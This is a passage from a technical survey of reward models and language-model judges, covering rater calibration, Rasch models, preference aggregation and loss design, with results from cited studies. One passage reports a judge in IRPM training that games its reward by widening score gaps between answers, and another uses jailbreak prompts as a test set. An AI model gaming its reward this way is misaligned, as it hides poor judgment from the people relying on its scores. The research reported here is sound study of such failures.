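Both sets of scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Normalising removes any effect of one rater's leniency, but it also removes any real difference in quality between the two sets of answers. The six scores alone are not enough to tell whether one rater was more lenient or saw better answers.

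Answers that both raters score can show how much of the gap comes from the raters and how much from the answers. Suppose the lenient rater also scores the strict rater's worst and best answers, and gives them 6 and 8 instead of 2 and 4. Both scores are four points higher, so the strict rater's 2, 3 and 4 correspond to 6, 7 and 8 on the lenient rater's scale. The strict rater's set then averages 7 and the lenient rater's averages 8, so four points of the original five-point gap came from the raters and one from the answers. One shared answer is enough to find the shift, but a second is needed to check whether one rater also spreads scores more widely. Real scores contain random error, so a developer needs more than two shared answers.

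Assigning answers to raters at random can partly replace having them score the same answers. Each rater's set then has the same quality on average, so a difference between two raters' averages that persists over many answers must come from the raters. With only three answers each, however, one rater may easily get a better set by luck. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) gives small samples as one reason why corrections for differences between raters often fail. It quotes John Langford, a programme chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful".

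### Matching whole distributions

Standardisation adjusts only the average and the spread. If one rater bunches scores near the top and another spreads them evenly, a developer can match the whole distribution instead:

$$t_j(s) = F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(F_j(s)\big)$$

Here $F_j(s)$ is the share of rater $j$'s scores that are no higher than $s$, and $F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}$ gives the score at the same percentile of a reference distribution. A rater's 90th-percentile score becomes the 90th-percentile score in the reference. The method keeps the order of each rater's scores but discards the size of the gaps between them, as quantile rewards do.

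In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared this method with simply shifting the average. Their judge, Qwen3-8B, read a summary of how a user had rated earlier conversations and predicted that user's satisfaction, from 1 to 5, with replies in a different kind of task. The researchers then fitted its scores to the user's past ratings. They tested the corrections on 20 users and measured agreement with a statistic that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

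| Judge | Agreement with the user's scores |
|---|---|
| Without the summary of past ratings | 0.071 |
| With the summary | 0.281 |
| With the summary, average shifted | 0.339 |
| With the summary, whole distribution matched | 0.337 |

Matching the whole distribution was no better than shifting the average, and both mattered much less than telling the judge what the user wanted. Both corrections assume that the user is about as satisfied with the new kind of task as with the old ones. If the assistant is good at recipes but bad at planning holidays, calibration hides part of that difference, just as standardisation hid which set of answers was better.

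### A fixed set of anchors

Having every judge score the same set of items avoids this problem. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) built such a set from recorded conversations between strangers, who had reported afterwards how well the conversation went. The researchers converted these reports into a success score between 0 and 1, and had four language models score the conversations from 0 to 10.

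They considered only corrections that multiply a judge's scores by a positive number and add a constant, and fitted both numbers on 8, 32 or 128 anchor conversations. They then measured how far apart the judges' and people's score distributions were on other conversations. With 32 well-chosen anchors, the average distance fell from 0.69 to 0.48 when they matched the mean and standard deviation, and to 0.41 when they minimised the distance directly. Matching the lowest and highest scores increased the distance, presumably because two extreme scores are a poor guide to the rest.

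Züfle and colleagues recommend calibrating judges with the simpler of the two good methods on a fixed set of 32 conversations. A developer runs a new judge on the set and calculates the mean and standard deviation of its scores. The developer then rescales the judge's scores to match the mean and standard deviation of people's scores for the same conversations, which are 0.785 and 0.094. A score two standard deviations above the judge's mean therefore becomes $0.785 + 2 \times 0.094 = 0.973$.

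That number looks like a human score but predicts one poorly. The best single-conversation judge had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the participants' scores. If its Pearson correlation is also about 0.3, conversations it places two standard deviations above the mean will have human scores averaging only 0.6 standard deviations above the human mean, or about 0.84. Matching the distributions makes a weak judge's scores as varied as people's, but most of that variation is unrelated to people's judgments.

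The correction carried over to a new setting only in that it made judges' scores comparable with each other. In 200 voice conversations about booking or changing flights, with AI systems or a human agent, it reduced the average distance between the judges' overall scores from 1.44 to 0.29. It couldn't improve any judge's ranking, because multiplying scores by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change their order. Most judges picked the more capable agent no more often than the rule "choose the shorter conversation", which was right 65.0% of the time. Human raters agreed with each other in 84.2% of cases.

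### Rasch models and severity

Psychologists and educational testers have long faced the same problem with examiners who mark different scripts. Their standard tool is the *Rasch model*, one of a family called *item response theory*. It estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the raters together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply a version with several kinds of parameter to language models:

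$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

For a rating of answer quality, $\theta_n$ would be the quality of answer $n$, $\delta_i$ the difficulty of criterion $i$, and $\alpha_j$ the severity of rater $j$. The threshold $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of moving from score $k-1$ to score $k$, so the steps on the scale need not be equal. Suppose a rater is equally likely to give an answer a 3 or a 4. For a rater whose severity is 1 higher, the odds of a 4 over a 3 are lower by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. If that rater gives one of the two scores, it has a 27% chance of being a 4.

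Software estimates each rater's severity and each answer's quality by finding the values that make the recorded scores most probable. It still needs answers that raters have in common, or some other link between raters, because otherwise adding 1 to a rater's severity and 1 to the quality of every answer that rater scored would leave all the predictions unchanged.

Sachdeva and Boudol used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness, from general sentiment to calls for genocide. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from people's ratings, then used nine language models' ratings of 70 comments to estimate each model's severity, meaning its reluctance to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended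 to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

A single severity correction wouldn't have made the models' ratings match people's, though. Of 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The models were more likely than expected to apply the general label "hate speech", but generally less likely to label a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence. Severity also varied with the comment's target, and all nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall severity predicted. A correction that fixes a judge's average can therefore leave it too strict on some topics and too lenient on others.

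Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the nine models significantly more severe, and for GPT-OSS 120B the odds of moving up a step on the scale fell by a factor of 1.84. On the most extreme questions, the models' thresholds were out of order, meaning that a higher step was sometimes no harder to reach than a lower one. This suggests that the categories didn't work as a scale. The models agreed closely on some of the same questions, so a developer who checked only agreement would have missed the fault. The study used comments written by people, and the models' severity may be quite different when they judge chatbot answers.

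### Putting different prompts on one scale

Prompts can need calibration as much as raters do, because the same Bradley–Terry reward, or the same gap between two rewards, can mean different things on different prompts.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, link prompts through shared criteria. They work on search engines, where the "answers" to a query are documents:

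1. A language model compares the documents for each query, and these comparisons give every document a Bradley–Terry score $\hat\theta$.
2. The model also decides whether each document meets five yes-or-no criteria, which are the same for all queries. The easiest asks whether the document is on the topic, and a harder one asks whether it directly answers the question.
3. An item response model then finds a shift $a_q$ and a positive stretch $t_q$ for each query $q$, so that the rescaled scores predict the yes-or-no decisions:

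$$P(\text{document meets criterion } c) = \sigma\big(\gamma_c\,(t_q\hat\theta + a_q - b_c)\big)$$

The difficulty $b_c$ and sharpness $\gamma_c$ of each criterion are the same for all queries, which puts the scores on a common scale. The rescaling never changes the order of the documents for a given query.

The stretch varied about threefold across queries, from 0.86 at the 5th percentile to 2.72 at the 95th. With no shift, a document with a Bradley–Terry score of 1 would have a 54% chance of directly answering the question at the lower stretch and a 91% chance at the higher one, but its raw score would be the same in both cases. Group standardisation would introduce a different error by giving every query the same spread. The shared criteria allow us to estimate how large each query's spread should be.

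Schmidt and colleagues checked the result against relevance grades from 46 people who hadn't seen the scores. Across queries, the correlation between a query's average document score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795.

A developer could try the same approach on chatbot answers, but criteria that mean the same thing for a poem and a medical answer would be harder to find. Even good criteria would show only that two answers are equally good of their kind, so they wouldn't provide the exchange rate missing from Whitfill and Slocum's example.

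### Scores with unknown distortions

All these methods assume that distortion takes a particular form, such as a shift, a stretch or a fixed severity. Wang and Shah ask how useful scores are without this assumption. In their model, a rater's scores can be any function of true quality that preserves its order, even one chosen by an adversary. Many researchers had concluded that only the rankings are useful in such conditions.

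Suppose two raters each score one of two answers, and a coin toss decides who scores which. Neither rater has ranked the two answers, so a rule based on ranks can only guess. Choosing the answer with the higher score is no better than guessing if one rater's scores are always above the other's. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule is better than guessing in every case.

A randomised rule is. If the two scores differ by $g$, choose the answer with the higher score with probability

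$$\frac{1 + w(g)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example with } w(g) = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

and otherwise choose the other one. The wider the gap, the more the rule trusts the scores. Suppose the strict rater would give the better answer a 4 and the worse one a 2, while the lenient rater would give them 9 and 7:

| Who scores the better answer | Score of the better answer | Score of the worse answer | Gap | Chance that the rule is right |
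|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 9 | 2 | 7 | 93.8% |
| Strict rater | 4 | 7 | 3 | 12.5% |

Both assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 53.1% of the time. The gap is wider in the first row because the lenient rater scores the better answer, which raises the higher score, and the strict rater scores the worse one, which lowers the lower score. This holds for any distortion that keeps the order. If the raters' scales overlap enough that the better answer scores higher under both assignments, the rule is right more than half the time in both cases.

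The coin toss is essential. If the lenient rater always received the worse answer, the rule would be right only 12.5% of the time.

Wang and Shah extend the result to ranking many items when each reviewer scores a random pair. If every true ranking is equally likely beforehand, a randomised method that uses the scores recovers the exact ranking more often than any method that uses only the reviewers' rankings, however the scores are distorted.

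The advantage can be small, and the randomised rule can be less accurate when raters are calibrated. In a simulation with perfectly calibrated raters, choosing the higher score was always right, while the randomised rule was right about 62.5% of the time. When one rater added a constant to every score, choosing the higher score was no better than guessing, and the randomised rule was right about 54.5% of the time. The theorem is therefore more useful as a refutation of the claim that uncalibrated scores contain only an order than as a practical method.

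It also applies only to careful raters. The comparison with rankings assumes that a rater who scores two items would rank them in the same order. Wang and Shah have in mind peer reviewers and participants in laboratory tests, who take time over each item. They exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where scores and rankings may conflict and rankings are often easier to give. Shah and colleagues' experiments on Mechanical Turk used such tasks.

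### When people want different things

No rescaling can reconcile people who prefer different answers, so training has to combine their judgments somehow. When their data is pooled, the training loss determines how, even if the developer never considers the question. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that regression on scores learns the average score, while a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory that gives each answer's average chance of beating the others.

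Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Information about a grant for low-income students helps a minority a great deal and slightly inconveniences the rest. If it is worth 10 points to 20% of users and -1 point to the others, its average value is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points, so regression on accurate scores would favour including it. In comparisons it loses 80% of the time, so the reward model learns to score answers higher without it.

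The Borda count can also go against the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%, so the reward model puts B first. Without C in the dataset, it would have put A first. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

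Even when evaluators disagree, comparisons provably rank answers by their average scores if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and a mild further condition holds. The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others do.

Gölz and colleagues show that the damage can be worse when training limits how far the policy may move from the reference model. The worst-case loss of average utility from the usual reward-model approach then grows exponentially with $\eta$, the sharpness of people's choices. If the sampling method makes some answers more likely to be paired with each other, the loss can't be bounded in terms of $\eta$ alone. Nash learning from human feedback keeps its worst-case factor of about $\eta/2$ in all these cases. In the example above it would choose A, with or without C, though this may still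 be wrong if the 40% who put A last dislike it intensely.

How much people differ in practice is harder to establish. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects. They rated up to four answers to their opening message with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden number from 1 to 100. Among participants in the United States, the most popular model was the top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% by chance. Some of the remaining 55% must be random error rather than a difference in values, since a person who rated the same answers again might choose differently.

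A higher average can also conceal losses for some groups. Kirk and colleagues ran simulations in which different groups chose one model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction in the whole US sample was higher than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off.

### Predicting how people will split

A developer can keep more of this information by training an evaluator to predict the spread of judgments as well as their average. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this by giving each answer a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ instead of a single reward. The chance that someone prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is then

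$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0, $a$ wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% of the time when both are 2. Training finds the means and standard deviations that make the recorded choices most probable.

They tested this on a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and the other half harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. They then gave each reward model pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people had written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer higher. A second version of their method predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, and it gave the clearest result:

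| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Predicts the spread, uses the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Predicts the spread, uses the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer by a very low percentile of its predicted distribution, which penalises answers that do well on one objective and badly on the other. Predicting the spread didn't help by itself. Using a low percentile is a decision to be cautious, and it would also penalise the grant information that most students disliked slightly. The researchers evaluated only the reward models and didn't train a policy on them. The formula treats the two scores in a comparison as independent, although the same person judges both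 answers.

A judge that compares answers can instead predict what share of people would prefer each one. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, argue that a judge trained on majority verdicts treats an 80–20 split like a unanimous one, which hides the minority. Their judge states a probability $p$ that a random member of the population prefers the second answer. It learns from single votes, where $y$ is 1 if the voter preferred the second answer and 0 otherwise, and its reward is

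$$R = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

A judge gets the highest average reward by reporting the share it expects. If 80% of people prefer the second answer, a judge that predicts 0.8 gets an average reward of 0.84, while one that predicts 1 gets 0.80. One vote per pair is therefore enough, provided there are many pairs. With 50,000 votes in total, training on 50,000 pairs with one vote each worked better than imitating the observed shares on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the average squared error of the predicted share was 0.076 with single votes and 0.097 with ten. Asking the untrained model for its confidence gave 0.126. Rescaling that model's token probabilities with one fitted number gave 0.084, so much of the improvement did not require retraining the judge.

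The votes in this experiment came from Gemini-2.5-Flash playing randomly chosen characters, so the results show that a judge can learn the distribution of another model's verdicts, but not that it can predict how real people divide. Li, Li and colleagues also tested their judges on 1,000 comparisons by human experts, where Gemma agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time and GPT-4 66.5%. That test measured agreement with the majority, not how well the judges predicted the split. Even a perfect prediction of each side's share of the votes wouldn't show how strongly either side feels.

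### How much each person counts

Standardising each person's scores is meant to correct for differences in how people use the scale, but when people want different things, it also affects how much each person's preferences count. Suppose one person gives answer A a 9 and answer B a 1, and two others give A a 5 and B a 6. A has the higher average, 6.3 against 4.3. After the developer standardises the scores, each person contributes +1 to the answer they prefer and −1 to the other, so B wins by two votes to one.

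Whether standardisation helps depends on why the first person's scores are so far apart. If that person always uses the ends of the scale, standardisation stops their scores from outweighing the other two people's merely out of habit. But if the answer contains medical advice that matters far more to that person than to the others, standardisation removes the information that would justify giving their scores more weight. Raw scores aren't neutral either, since they give more influence to people who use extreme scores and reward exaggeration. The same choice arises when researchers divide each labeller's willingness to pay by its standard deviation, or rescale several criteria before adding them into one reward.

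*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) argues that giving everyone the same scale doesn't make their scores comparable, because a point may stand for a different amount of benefit to each person. Standardising the scores doesn't necessarily solve this, but shared reference points can help. In machine translation, for example, a developer could fix the ends of the scale by showing all raters the same correct and incorrect translations. It is less obvious what could fix the ends of a scale for answers about religion or abortion.

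Weighting all evaluators equally is also a choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that it suits a developer who wants to maximise people's immediate welfare, but is less appropriate if the scores are meant to express considered judgments about what is good overall, including on legal and moral questions. The paper recommends deciding on the goal first, then choosing the method of combining judgments that best serves it given the available information.

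## Experiments on reward models trained from scores and from comparisons

Either scores or comparisons may produce a more accurate reward model, however a developer combines the evaluators' judgments. A fair test needs both kinds of judgment for the same answers. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected both for HelpSteer2-Preference.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Three to five annotators compared most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and dropped pairs where even those three disagreed widely or the average rounded to a tie. This left 7,118 pairs. The two formats mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the grade of a comparison and the difference in helpfulness ratings. The comparisons still added information, because annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

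The researchers then trained several reward models, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A model gets a pair right if it scores the better answer higher.

| Training loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | |
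| Bradley–Terry, grade ignored | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry weighted by grade | 92.7 | 93.7 |

With this many pairs, each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so 93.0 and 92.7 are effectively equal. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The model trained on both ratings and comparisons scored highest, at 93.7. Its 0.7-point lead could be due to chance or to having more annotations.

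Regression orders answers well even though its loss treats each answer separately. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) explains this with a bound. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the predicted scores have a root-mean-square error of $e$, the predicted gap between two answers' scores has a root-mean-square error of at most $2e$. Because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4, the predicted chance of preferring one answer is off by at most $e/2$ on average. Accurate scores therefore guarantee accurate comparisons, though the converse doesn't hold.

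The regression model's predictions mostly stayed between 0 and 4, a scale on which each whole number had a written meaning, such as "mostly helpful" for 3. The rewards from the best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. A developer who wants to discard every answer below "mostly helpful" can therefore use the regression model, but not the Bradley–Terry model.

### Harder benchmarks and more data

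High accuracy on RewardBench was a poor predictor of accuracy on other benchmarks. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a well-known reward model trained on comparisons. The model scored 93.8 on RewardBench but only 67.3 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect small errors and is unaffected by style. On PPE, which combines human votes from Chatbot Arena with questions that have checkable answers, it scored 55.7, not far above chance.

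Some of the Skywork reward model's success on RewardBench may reflect agreement with GPT-4. Part of the benchmark treats GPT-4's judgments as correct, and Skywork's training data seems to have included GPT-4 judgments too. The model beat Nvidia's best reward model by 11 to 19 points on the difficult chat subsets labelled by GPT-4, but the two were within about two points of each other on those labelled by people.

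A newer dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, has more than 40,000 graded comparisons. Song and colleagues cut these to about 21,000, mainly by removing ties and slight preferences, and trained Qwen3-32B on the remainder in four ways.

| Evaluator | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, regression | 70.7 | 67.1 |
| Reward model, Bradley–Terry | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| Judge that compares two answers | 84.3 | 71.1 |
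| Judge that scores one answer | 79.6 | 74.6 |

Bradley–Terry did better than regression here, but the dataset has no ratings of single answers, so this wasn't a fair test of training on real scores. JudgeBench also has only 350 pairs, which gives each figure a standard error of about 2.5 points. The judges, which write a critique before giving a verdict, beat the reward models by a clearer margin. In a test on a smaller scoring judge, removing the critique lowered average accuracy from 74.0% to 71.6%, so the critique probably explains only part of the judges' advantage.

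### Putting the grade into the loss

Developers can use the grade of a comparison to set a margin, a weight or a soft label. Let $\Delta$ be the winner's reward minus the loser's. The last two columns show how strongly each loss pushes to increase $\Delta$ for a "much better" pair when $\Delta$ is 2 or 4, with margin $m = 3$ and soft label $p = 0.95$.

| Method | Loss | Push at $\Delta = 2$ | Push at $\Delta = 4$ |
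|---|---|---|---|
| Grade ignored | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$ | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Weight | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Soft label | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | 0.07 | −0.03 |

Unlike the margin and the weight, a soft label sets a target for the gap between the two rewards. It treats "much better" as a 95% chance of winning, which corresponds to a gap of 2.9, and training narrows any wider gap.

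In each case someone has to choose the numbers. Setting $m$ to 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the grades are equally spaced, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does by default, but annotators may well see a bigger step from "better" to "much better" than from "slightly better" to "better".

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the spacing from the data instead. Their method, ordinal regression, places thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$ on the reward gap $\Delta = r(A) - r(B)$, with mirror images below zero for cases where B is better. The chances of the possible grades are then

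$$P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(\zeta_1 - \Delta) - \sigma(-\zeta_1 - \Delta)$$

$$P(\text{A slightly better}) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - \Delta)$$

$$P(\text{A better}) = \sigma(\zeta_3 - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_2 - \Delta), \qquad P(\text{A much better}) = 1 - \sigma(\zeta_3 - \Delta)$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the gap is 2. The model then gives "much better" a probability of 27%, "better" 35%, "slightly better" 20%, a tie 11%, and any preference for B 8%. Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to make the recorded grades as probable as possible. If the model puts every training pair in the right interval, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all rewards and thresholds together, so the researchers add a penalty on large thresholds.

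The method also accommodates ties, which the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does not. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains reward models for video, reports that a model trained with the ordinary loss often leaves sizeable gaps between the rewards it assigns to tied items. A version of the loss that allows for ties shrinks those gaps towards zero.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of Nvidia's two datasets. Averaging their results over the six combinations gives:

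| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Weight | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinal regression | 78.5 | 63.8 |

Ordinal regression had the best averages but beat all three alternatives in only seven of the twelve individual tests. The researchers ran each setting with one random seed, and these tests didn't include a reward model that ignored the grade. Ordinal regression is therefore a reasonable default, but the results don't show that it is reliably better.

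They also checked whether the reward model could predict the grade itself. On validation data from HelpSteer3, it predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one grade about 85% of the time. Accuracy was lower on 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2. The table compares the model with the other methods and with a rule that always predicts a tie. For the other methods, the researchers fitted thresholds after training. The figures for the tie rule come from the grade distribution that Wang and colleagues report for the whole dataset.

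| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Weight, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Always predict a tie | about 22% | about 55% |

Ordinal regression did learn something about the strength of preferences, though its score of 72.5% is less impressive given that a rule that ignores the answers scored 55%. The other methods did worse than that rule, which suggests a problem with how the researchers fitted the thresholds. They used the pairs they had trained the reward models on, where the gaps are likely to be wider than on new pairs. Fitting the thresholds on separate pairs would have been a fairer test.

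On RewardBench, ordinal regression made 282 errors and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model made 433. In the pairs each model ranked wrongly, the average gap between the two rewards was 0.50 for ordinal regression and 3.83 for Bradley–Terry. But the penalty on thresholds also keeps all of ordinal regression's rewards small. Dividing every reward by ten would make the gaps ten times smaller without correcting any ranking, so the gaps are comparable only after putting both models on the same scale.

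A developer can also use grades to decide which pairs to keep. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter judge, Song and colleagues raised average accuracy from 70.7% to 72.9% by removing ties and slight preferences, even though this left less data. Requiring a wider score gap for "much better" pairs raised it to 74.0%.

### Training a scoring judge from comparisons

Judges that compare answers are accurate, but using them in training requires many judgments. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes $100 \times 99/2 = 4{,}950$ judgments, or 9,900 if each pair is judged in both orders, while scoring them takes 100. Developers can make fewer comparisons by running a knockout tournament or comparing every answer with one reference answer, but they then learn less about how the answers compare with one another.

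When Song and colleagues trained a policy, judging took 560 seconds per step with RM-R1, a judge that compares responses, and 210 seconds with their own scoring judge. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model took 133 seconds, but it gives no reasons for its scores.

Datasets of human scores are scarcer than datasets of comparisons, so several groups have trained scoring judges from comparisons alone. The basic procedure in *IRPM* is:

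1. Take a pair of answers of which people preferred one.
2. Show the judge each answer separately and sample several critiques, each ending in a score from 0 to 10.
3. Calculate the average score of each answer.
4. Reward a critique of the preferred answer if its score is above the rejected answer's average. Reward a critique of the rejected answer if its score is below the preferred answer's average.
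5. Update the judge with GRPO, so that rewarded critiques and scores become more likely.

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same rule. In its example, the preferred answer's scores average 7.1 and the rejected answer's average 5.2. A critique that gives the preferred answer 8.2 receives a reward, and one that gives it 4.3 doesn't. A critique that gives the rejected answer 4 receives a reward, and one that gives it 7.2 doesn't.

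Comparing each score with an average makes the reward less noisy than comparing it with a single score. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Arrow*, calculate the chance that a score falls on the correct side. If scores vary normally with standard deviation $s$ around means that differ by $d$, and the average contains $n$ scores, the chance is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right)$$

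When $d = s$, the chance is 76% with one opposing score and 81% with four.

The *IRPM* experiments also tested a reward that grew with the size of the score gap, as the Bradley–Terry formula would suggest. Training collapsed because the judge could always increase its reward by moving the two answers' scores further apart, even when they were already in the right order, and GRPO's standardisation magnified the remaining differences. The versions that worked best rewarded only the correct order. Comparisons can therefore teach a judge which answer should score higher, but this training does little to make the size of the gap meaningful.

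*PaTaRM* gives the judge a few fixed criteria and has it write one to three more for each prompt. Jian and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the same data for comparison:

| Evaluator | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| Bradley–Terry, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 |
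| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 |

Bradley–Terry training did best on RewardBench but left accuracy on RM-Bench slightly below that of the untrained judge. The researchers also used the 8B evaluators to choose the best of eight answers from the small model Qwen3-4B. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, PaTaRM's choices beat a fixed opponent 20.0% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model's choices won 14.7% of the time, barely better than the 14.2% for random choices. With answers from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, both evaluators' choices won about 59.9% of the time. PaTaRM also writes out its reasoning and criteria, so we can't attribute its advantage to the training signal alone.

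### Rubrics and ties

A trained judge can still tie two answers by giving them the same score. *IRPM*'s 32-billion-parameter judge tied 8.2% of pairs across four benchmarks. Averaging eight scores for each answer reduced this to 0.47% and raised average accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4%, but judging took eight times as much computation.

Rubrics made of yes-or-no criteria are especially prone to ties, because the score is usually the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. With five equally weighted criteria, only six scores are possible, and two answers that meet all five will tie even if one is much better.

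*Rubric-Arrow* replaces each yes or no with the judge's probability of answering yes minus its probability of answering no. If the judge is 95% sure that one answer meets a criterion and 60% sure that another does, they earn 0.9 and 0.2 instead of 1 each. Jiang and colleagues tested this on pairs from two instruction-following benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Ties under yes-or-no scoring | Correct, ties broken by a coin toss | Correct, scored by probability |
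|---|---|---|---|
| InfoBench | 140 of 488 | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| IFBench | 115 of 444 | 70.4% | 70.9% |

Using the judge's probabilities helped on InfoBench but was only slightly better than chance on IFBench, where it resolved 68 of the 115 ties correctly and reversed some correct decisions. A judge's confidence that an answer meets a criterion doesn't necessarily measure how well the answer meets it.

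*Rubric-Arrow* also trains a model to write the rubrics. A second model, the judge, applies them, and the researchers alternate between the two, holding one fixed while they train the other. The rubric writer receives a reward when its rubric leads the judge to score the preferred answer higher, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics. This stage uses only comparisons, but a short warm-up before it uses verdicts from GPT-5-mini. Average accuracy over ten tests was 69.3% after the warm-up and 73.1% after the full training.

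### Scoring and comparing judges trained on the same pairs

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a comparing judge and a scoring judge on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. The comparing judge was rewarded for picking the better answer. The scoring judge saw one answer at a time and was rewarded when it gave the better answer the higher score.

They report that scoring was more accurate, but their measure requires a comparing judge to be right in both orders, while a scoring judge only has to score the better response higher once, with ties counted as errors. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, compare the formats more evenly. They show the comparing judge's average accuracy over the two orders and the scoring judge's accuracy with half a point for each tie.

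| Test and judge size | Comparing, right in both orders | Scoring, ties as errors | Comparing, average of orders | Scoring, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, 8B | 39.1% | 53.8% | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| PPE Correctness, 70B | 61.2% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| JudgeBench, 8B | 42.0% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| JudgeBench, 70B | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

By the more even standard, neither format is consistently better. The scoring judge's advantage is that it gives a tie when it is uncertain, while an uncertain comparing judge picks a winner that may depend on the order of the two responses. On PPE Correctness, the 8B comparing judge changed its verdict with the order in 36.8% of pairs, while the scoring judge tied on only 9.4%. Rewarding the comparing judge only when it was right in both orders reduced the changed verdicts to 28.7%.

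### Whether the gaps between scores mean anything

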